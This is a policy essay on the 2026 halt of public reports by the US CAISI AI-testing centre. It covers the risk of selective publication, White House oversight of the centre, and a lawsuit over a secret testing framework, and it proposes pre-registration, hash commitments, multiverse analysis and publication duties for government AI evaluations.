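On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented a new executive order. The Journal cited unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

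Publication reportedly stopped because officials increasingly feared that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to help with cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed report could show an attacker which model to use and for what. A White House spokeswoman didn't address the halt directly and told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

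President Trump had signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. It requires the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The agencies use this process to decide the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't define. A separate voluntary framework lets developers give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to such models before release, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026).

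Classified benchmarks hide more from the public than held-out ones. CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks secret but publishes the scores and a description of the tasks. With a classified benchmark, the government can also withhold the scores and the threshold. The director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A developer could therefore learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning by how much, and nobody outside the government could check whether the agencies had applied the same threshold to its competitors.

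CAISI isn't one of the three agencies. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Brennan Center questioned whether CISA could do its share, because the agency had lost a third of its workforce and almost all of its top career managers under the Trump administration.

On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the halt. Budd (2026) supported the effort to secure critical systems and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and companies, and that CAISI could work alongside the NSA.

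Budd also valued CAISI's reports for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for helping companies "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Warning companies about security risks is a good reason to publish. But if officials valued the reports mainly because they made Chinese models look bad, they would have less reason to publish a report that didn't.

### What CAISI has published since

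Two sets of results came out despite the halt. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17, and the Kimi K3 results followed six days later. No official has publicly explained these exceptions. The full GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so somebody edited it between completion and release. Updating the market value is harmless, but the report has no list of changes to show whether anything else was edited.

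In late November, NIST's page for the centre still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment as news. The page showed no later assessment, but it isn't a full record, since it omits the Kimi K3 test. On November 8, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That description fits the months after July but is too sweeping for the whole period after June.

The reported halt was meant to last while agencies implemented the executive order. The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the voluntary framework. Agencies may still have had other parts of the order to carry out, but the original reason for the pause was weaker by the autumn.

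Some accounts credit CAISI with 40 evaluations. Neither the centre's page about itself nor its two July assessments gives that total, and there is no public list of tested models to check it against. AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026) reports that CAISI's agreements with American developers also provide for tests before a model's release, so the true number is probably much larger than the number of published reports. Even a confirmed total of 40 would be of limited use unless the government also disclosed which models it had tested and which results it had held back.

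### How accurate reports can mislead

Suppose an agency compares an American model with a Chinese one on ten tests. The American model leads by 10 points on six tests and trails by 10 points on the other four, so its average lead is two points. If the agency publishes only the six tests the American model won, readers see an average lead of 10 points, even though every published number is correct.

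Selective publication can also produce an apparent lead where none exists. Suppose the two models are equally good, but the measured difference between them varies by chance, normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of five points. The American model will come out ahead in about half the tests, and its average lead in those tests will be σ√(2/π), or about four points. An agency that published only those tests would appear to have found a consistent American lead.

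CAISI's record more closely fits a slightly different problem, selective publication by country. Suppose an agency finds serious security flaws in three of ten Chinese models and three of ten American ones, but publishes only the reports on the Chinese models. Readers would see no reports of flaws in American models and might conclude that such flaws are a Chinese problem, although the agency found them equally often in both countries' models.

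Both assessments CAISI released in July were about Chinese models, so this is a real risk. But CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, also Chinese models, came before the halt. The July assessments weren't uniformly unfavourable either. CAISI reported that none of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2 and that the model's cyber skills were only about four months behind.

Security concerns could also produce this pattern without any wish to flatter American companies. Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight Chinese model and run a public benchmark on it, so withholding CAISI's score protects little. But outsiders can't measure an American model with its filters off, and a published score would show attackers what they could gain by getting past the filters or stealing the model. According to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret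 rules for AI model release* (2026), the voluntary framework covers models that developers don't release openly. The framework's secrecy would therefore apply mainly to American models, while CAISI could keep reporting on Chinese ones.

The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether officials deliberately treated American and Chinese models differently. Either way, readers can't use the published assessments to judge how often American models have similar weaknesses. UK AISI published scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, so another government thought it safe to release at least some cyber results for American models. A duty to publish results by a set date, with exceptions for dangerous details, would make selective publication easier to detect.

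### Whom the testers answer to

CAISI has had little stable leadership. In April 2026, the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became CAISI's acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). News of the resignation came out three days after the GLM-5.2 assessment and three days before the Kimi K3 results.

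The centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after a September order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The new term usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and the change confused some agencies (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order applied to every department, so the renaming alone isn't evidence that the centre's mission had changed.

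The changes in who manages the centre matter more. In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions.

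If that account is right, Kratsios had a role in managing CAISI around the time he publicly accused Moonshot of copying an American model and CAISI tested Moonshot's newest one. There is no evidence that he influenced the test, and UK AISI's participation would have made that harder. But his role would still be a conflict of interest, for the same reason that a court would not let a party to a dispute supervise even an honest expert witness.

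The Associated Press published a fuller account on November 8, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials told AP reporter Garance Burke that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

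Critics of the arrangement feared officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, and more money could pay for wider tests than the two that Kimi K3 received.

The Associated Press didn't report any altered finding. The centre was also never independent of politicians, since it belongs to a department whose secretary had used its first DeepSeek report to declare American dominance. An informal reporting line can also make it harder to tell who blocked a report, because a formal superior's decision usually leaves a record and an informal request may not. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues for establishing CAISI in law, which could at least settle who is in charge of it.

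### The lawsuit over the testing framework

The White House hadn't published the voluntary framework either as of September 10, according to CBS News (2026). When it announced in August that the framework was complete, an unnamed official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Londoño (2026) criticised this secrecy in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argued that the purpose of a government test is to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, and that people can't trust one they never see. They may suspect favouritism if the government approves a model, or political punishment if it blocks one. Londoño accepted that the government should withhold details that would help attackers, but saw no reason to hide the definition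 of a covered model or the criteria for judging it.

On August 7, the non-profit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies, their terms and the rules for granting early access to models. On September 1, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. It argued that new models were going through the review every few weeks, so records released at the usual pace would come too late to be useful.

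The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents. Cairncross's office told the organisation of the refusal in a letter, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The lawsuit doesn't challenge the halt on CAISI's reports. CAISI isn't a defendant, and Protect Democracy expressly left out the classified benchmarks and thresholds. A complete victory would therefore reveal which developers take part and on what terms, but not how any model scored. That would give outsiders a first idea of how much testing goes on without a published result.

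## Pre-registration and disclosure for state evaluations

Protect Democracy's lawsuit could reveal which developers take part in government testing, but not whether an agency picked its benchmarks, reference models or headline after seeing the scores. Medical researchers had the same problem with drug trials. Since about 2000, one of their main remedies has been pre-registration, which means recording a study's questions, methods and planned analysis before its results exist.

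Pre-registration works because an evaluator who can choose among many results afterwards will probably find something to report. Suppose two models are equally good, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck. With nine independent tests, the chance that at least one shows a difference is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Naming one main test in advance keeps the chance at 5%.

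### Evidence from heart trials and a many-analysts study

The best-known figures come from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which covers the large randomised trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Research teams had registered all of the later trials before publishing, but none of the earlier ones.

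In 12 of the 25 registered trials, patients improved significantly on a measure of heart health other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, they might have claimed success in about half of the trials, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. All the trials after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so nobody can separate its effect from that of other changes around that time. Ordinary heart care had improved, for example, which makes the extra benefit of a new treatment harder to detect. Tougher comparisons are a less likely explanation, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%).

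Registration also does little good unless somebody compares the final report with the plan. When Ben Goldacre's team at Oxford checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals, only nine had reported their outcomes as planned.

Even a faithful report gives only one of the possible analyses. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues published a study in which 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The estimated odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 11% lower than for light-skinned players to almost three times as high. The teams adjusted for different factors and used different statistical models. Any one team could have registered its plan and followed it exactly, and its report would still have shown readers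 only one of the 29 results.

Pre-registration also doesn't correct a slanted question. CAISI could have announced in advance that it would compare DeepSeek's security only with that of GPT-5 and Opus 4, or count only the Chinese government's narratives, and then followed that plan. The risk is greater with AI models than with new drugs because successive models tend to have similar weaknesses. An agency that knows which benchmarks Chinese models do badly on can fill its suite with those benchmarks before the next model comes out. Registration would at least let critics object to the suite before anyone knew the scores.

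### A one-page registration

The draft below is for an invented case in which an agency plans to test Model X, an open-weight Chinese model. The numbers are examples, and another agency could reasonably choose different ones.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How many months is Model X behind the American frontier, what does it cost to use, and how easily can attackers hijack its agents? The agency expects it to be four to eight months behind and easier to hijack than American models. |
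| Reference models | The three highest-scoring closed American models on public sale, the highest-scoring American open-weight model and the highest-scoring earlier Chinese model, all according to the agency's latest published scale. The report names them and uses all five for every finding. |
| Tasks and weights | Version 3.1 of the agency's suite. Cyber, software, science and mathematics count 25% each, split equally among the benchmarks in each field. |
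| Lag | The time between the release of the first American model to reach Model X's score and the release of Model X. |
| Cost formula | The price of all tokens, including those used on failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks solved. Prices come from developers' websites on the day of release, with and without temporary discounts. |
| Harm definitions | Hijacking: the agent completes the attacker's task. Harmful help: the answer includes a correct step that specialists have listed in advance as useful to an attacker. Refusing a harmless request is a separate fault. |
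| Grader | A program where possible. Otherwise, two language models from different developers grade the answers, and people who don't know which model wrote them check 200. If the people disagree with the grades more than 10% of the time, the agency doesn't use that test in its headline. |
| Exclusions | The agency drops a task only if it is faulty for every model. It repeats a failed run once and lists everything it leaves out. |
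| Result against the expected conclusion | A lag of less than three months, or a hijacking rate no higher than that of the American open-weight model. Either result goes in the first sentence of the summary. |
| Publication | Within 30 days of the release, whatever the results, with a list of departures from this plan. |

A rule on exclusions would have been useful for the DeepSeek V4 report. CAISI left two of its nine benchmarks out of the cost comparison. It omitted PortBench because its cost method couldn't yet handle continuous scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. Both reasons are plausible, but the exclusions could have affected the result. V4 was cheaper on five of the remaining seven benchmarks, so it could have been cheaper on anywhere from five to seven of the full nine. CAISI could have announced the PortBench exclusion before testing, but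 it couldn't have foreseen the failed run, so a plan also needs a rule for unexpected technical problems.

The hardest part of a pre-registration to write honestly is the result that would count against the expected conclusion, but an agency that can't name such a result isn't testing that conclusion.

A fuller plan would also specify the statistics. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy (how well a model does on the exact questions in a test) from generalised accuracy (how well it would do on the wider range of similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so an agency that picks the measure after seeing the results can choose whether to report a significant gap.

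### How a hash commits an agency to secret tasks

CAISI's claim that it committed to its suite before testing V4 may well be true, but readers can't check it. CAISI couldn't publish the held-out tasks without spoiling them. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the suite before testing would have solved this problem.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, which NIST has adopted as a federal standard, always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to recover a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash.

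An agency could use this function as follows:

1. Before the model comes out, it puts the tasks, the grading programs and the registration into one file, *m*. It generates a long random number, *r*, and computes *h* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means joining the two together.
2. It publishes *h* somewhere it can't later change it, such as a newspaper or another institute's register.
3. It tests the model and publishes the results.
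4. It gives *r* and *m* to an auditor, or to everyone once it has retired the tasks. Anyone who has both can recompute the hash. If it matches *h*, the agency had that exact file when it published *h*.

The random number prevents anyone from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only a list of nine benchmarks from a pool of 40 well-known ones, there would be about 273 million possible lists, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes to find the match.

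An agency can also hash each task separately, then combine the hashes in pairs until only one is left, an arrangement called a Merkle tree. With a set of 285 tasks, the size of CTF-Archive-Diamond, the agency could later reveal one task and use at most nine other hashes to prove that it was in the original set, while keeping the other 284 tasks secret.

A hash proves only that a file existed by a certain date. An agency could publish hashes of 20 different suites and later reveal only the most convenient one, so it should have to number its commitments and account for all of them. It could also test the model before publishing the hash, so the best protection is to publish the hash before the developer releases the model. DeepSeek released V4 a week before CAISI's report, so a hash from the day before the release would have been strong evidence that CAISI chose its suite without seeing V4's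 scores, though not that the tasks were fair.

### Reporting results under all reasonable choices

In 2016, Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the reasonable options for each decision, analyse the data under every combination and report all the results. The table is a small multiverse analysis of the scores CAISI published in its GLM-5.2 assessment, and shows Claude Opus 4.8's average lead over GLM-5.2 in percentage points. A critic might leave out PortBench because outsiders can't inspect the tasks, or ExploitBench because CAISI used its own reimplementation.

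| Benchmarks included | Fields weighted equally | Benchmarks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Without PortBench | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Without ExploitBench | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Without either | 5.6 | 3.4 |

Opus 4.8 is ahead in all eight cases, so a critic can't attribute its lead to these choices. The size of the lead is much less certain, since the largest figure is more than twice the smallest. Even the order of V4 and Opus 4.6 depends on the choice of tests and weights.

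Six decisions with three options each give 3⁶, or 729, possible analyses. Recalculating averages costs almost nothing, but retesting agents with other prompts or token budgets can be expensive. Evaluators must also decide which options are reasonable, and they could choose ones that favour their conclusion, so the registration should include the list of options.

### Letting outsiders check the work

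Transcripts record what a model read, wrote and did during a task. They can show errors that a score doesn't capture, such as an agent that found the answer online. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs, including those of any language model used as a grader, but doesn't tell them to publish the logs. Publishing them can do harm, because the transcript of a successful cyberattack may work as instructions for another, and any transcript of a held-out task reveals the task.

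Releasing a few sample tasks is safer and could let readers judge whether the test is sensible, but the evaluator can't reuse those tasks in a secret test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI safety institute on the website of the country's industry ministry (ISED), warns that developers can also use released questions to generate similar training data. It concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce this risk substantially.

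A right of reply would let the developer correct factual errors before publication. The US Government Accountability Office sends draft reports to the agencies it audits and prints their comments. CAISI did part of this for GLM-5.2 when it quoted Z.ai's claims about the model's coding ability and explained why its own results differed. With a right of reply, DeepSeek could have pointed out that the V4 cost comparison left out a 75% discount. The drawbacks are delay and the risk that a developer will use the draft to fix only the weaknesses tested or to prepare a publicity campaign. A deadline of a few days and a rule against sharing the secret tasks would limit both.

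An outside laboratory could rerun a sample of the secret tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether its scores matched. UK AISI could do this, but an institute in a country with less at stake would be more convincing. According to NIST, CAISI also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without receiving a copy of it, which could help outsiders check private tests. Every extra laboratory adds expense and another possible leak. American developers would also have to agree to let the outside laboratory test their models with the filters off.

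Dated change logs are the easiest measure to adopt. CAISI published its V4 evaluation on May 1 and updated it on May 2, but the page doesn't show what changed. The GLM-5.2 report also changed after its cover date, with no explanation. The Network's guidance recommends numbering each version of an evaluation so that readers can tell a major redesign from a bug fix. The main drawbacks are a little extra staff time and some embarrassment, since critics can quote a list of corrections.

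### A duty to publish

By mid-August 2026, CAISI had released five reports on Chinese open-weight models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). NIST has since posted a notice about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14. Outsiders don't know how many other tests CAISI has completed. If CAISI had to register each test at the start and either publish the result by a set date or explain the delay, readers could see which results were missing.

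Clinical trials show that a legal duty to report results isn't enough by itself. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results within a year of completion. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in 2020 that only 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline and 64% had posted results at all. An agency's duty to report its AI evaluations would therefore need some penalty, or at least a public list of overdue reports.

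The duty to publish bad results could also lead some American developers to stop cooperating with CAISI. CAISI needs their cooperation for many tests that it can run on Chinese open-weight models without the developers' help, so their withdrawal would make the published record even more lopsided. Congress could prevent this by requiring companies to cooperate, but that would be a much bigger step than asking CAISI to publish.

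### Separating officials' comments from results

NIST published CAISI's first DeepSeek findings in a press release that also contained Lutnick's claim that "American AI dominates". Rules for official statistics are meant to prevent this mixing of findings and political statements. Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics requires ministers' statements to be separate from the figures and to link to them. Statisticians also announce release dates in advance, so a minister can't easily delay bad news.

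In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's Statistical Policy Directive No. 4 requires statistical agencies to describe their data in policy-neutral press releases. Directive No. 3, which covers major economic indicators such as the unemployment rate, requires other executive branch officials to wait before commenting, and for decades the wait was one hour. These directives don't bind CAISI because it isn't a statistical agency.

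Similar rules would burden the government very little. Lutnick could have made the same statement an hour later under his own department's name, and journalists would have had time to read the findings first. But the rules can't stop a politician from exaggerating, and they can't protect the people who produce the figures. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day it published a weak jobs report.

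### What current guidance asks for

CAISI's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary. CAISI said it didn't plan to publish comments on the draft, so outsiders can't easily see which practices developers objected to. NIST AI 800-3, the companion publication on statistics, argues that evaluators should disclose their statistical model and its assumptions.

The International Network's members agreed on general principles at a meeting in late 2025. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should specify what they are testing for before they begin, and explain their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results. The members also wanted headline findings that non-specialists can understand. They left open how much information evaluators should share.

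The Network's guidance of July 2026 goes further and calls pre-registration best practice for AI evaluations. It defines pre-registration as documenting, reviewing and approving both the experiments and draft reports of the results before starting to set up the model. An agency would therefore have to write its report with the scores left blank, which would make it harder to change the emphasis later. But this appears only in the list of terms at the end, and the steps in the main text don't mention pre-registration by name.

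The main text does recommend a related precaution. Evaluators who adjust prompts or settings should do so on one part of a benchmark and report results from another part that they haven't looked at. This stops them from tuning a test until it gives the score they want. But the guidance doesn't cover safeguard tests or propensity tests, which measure how a model tends to behave, so it doesn't apply to CAISI's jailbreaking results or its count of party narratives. The Network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

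ISED recommends as much transparency as possible by default and adds a requirement that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer of the model they test. If CAISI extended this to its reference models, it would state in each comparison which American developers it had testing agreements with.

NIST has continued to publish drafts. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, released in August 2026, presents a structured method for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems. NIST is also accepting comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft about measuring how much AI improves people's performance, which it calls uplift.

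### Whether there is time for all this

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) criticizes the department for having published only three by June 2026, all weeks or months after the models came out and the analysis was finished. That seems too harsh on the V4 report, which appeared a week after the model, but it does fit CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2, which was finished 22 days after the model's release and published nine days after that.

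The agency can register a standard plan months before the model exists, so pre-registration needn't slow a 72-hour assessment and would leave fewer decisions to make after the release. The proposal is already close to a registration, because it calls for a standardised suite and advance notice of which developers the department will test.

Three days are enough for many automated tests, but probably not for a developer's reply, outside replication or careful human grading. The agency could publish the registered automated results first, label them preliminary and add the rest within a month. People may remember the first number and miss the correction. That risk may be worth taking to give early warning of an open-weight model that can carry out cyberattacks, but a cost comparison can wait until the full results are out.

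The 72-hour rule would apply only to Chinese systems. On its own, it would make the imbalance in published results permanent, so it should come with a deadline, even a longer one, for reports on American models.

CNAS also argues for measuring what Chinese systems can do instead of how far they trail American ones. A registration could do this without a reference model by setting a fixed threshold, such as completing a particular simulated attack in three of ten attempts. Yet the same summary repeats CAISI's twelvefold hijacking gap, a purely relative figure, and refers to GPT-5 and Opus 4 only as "U.S. counterparts". A rule requiring every ratio to appear with both rates and the models' names would make such omissions easier to spot.

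### Leaked tasks, classified findings and changing models

Fear of leaks is a good reason to keep test tasks secret, but not to avoid registering them, since a hash doesn't reveal them. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Readers depend more on the agency when tests are secret, so secret tests need outside auditors more than public tests do.

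Classified findings are harder to disclose, but an agency could publish the model's name, the test date and a hash of the classified report, so that anyone who later reads the report could check that it hadn't been changed. If even the model's name is sensitive, the agency could publish yearly totals, for example that it tested 12 American and nine Chinese models and found serious flaws in four of each. Such totals would reveal little to an attacker and help correct the impression left by the 2026 halt on publishing. But the public would have to trust whoever decided what counted as a serious flaw, unless an inspector general or a congressional committee could see the full reports.

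Models change quickly, but an agency can record exactly what it tested. For an open-weight model, it can publish a hash of the downloaded weights, and it should also describe how it ran them. CAISI, for example, used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. A closed model is harder to identify because its developer can change it without renaming it, so the report should give at least the test date and the version number.

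Test suites also have to change when models become too capable for them. To keep results comparable, an agency could test each new model on both the old suite and the new one for a while. CAISI changed its mix of benchmarks between the V4 and GLM-5.2 reports, and estimating GLM-5.2's lag with each mix would have shown how much of the apparent two-month improvement came from the change. Testing on both suites would mean running some tests that are no longer very informative.

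### Whether openness persuades opponents

In a 2019 Pew survey, 57% of Americans said they trusted research findings more when the data were publicly available. But people can't always predict what will change their minds, and experiments on whether openness increases trust have been less encouraging.

In 2013, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues reported that government transparency had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust in experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea, perhaps because people who learn more about how officials make decisions also learn about the flaws. Tobias Wingen and colleagues found in 2020 that learning about failed replications reduced people's trust in psychology, and found no evidence that telling them about new transparency measures restored it. Neither study looked at AI evaluations or at people who already saw the evaluator as a political opponent,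 so they are only a rough guide to how critics of CAISI would react.

Disclosure may affect experts more than the general public. Hartford and other critics can't inspect CAISI's private tests, so they can dismiss the tests as a whole. With the results for each task and an auditor's report, they could look for specific mistakes, and other experts could check their claims. Disclosure still wouldn't sway readers who reject anything from the Commerce Department or accept anything that makes DeepSeek look bad.

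Before the test, an agency could also publish its draft registration for two weeks and invite its critics, including Hartford, Z.ai and American open-weight developers, to suggest reference models and tasks. It could then explain which suggestions it had rejected. Critics would find it harder to dismiss a comparison they had helped design, and if the agency ignored a sensible objection, they could show when they had raised it.
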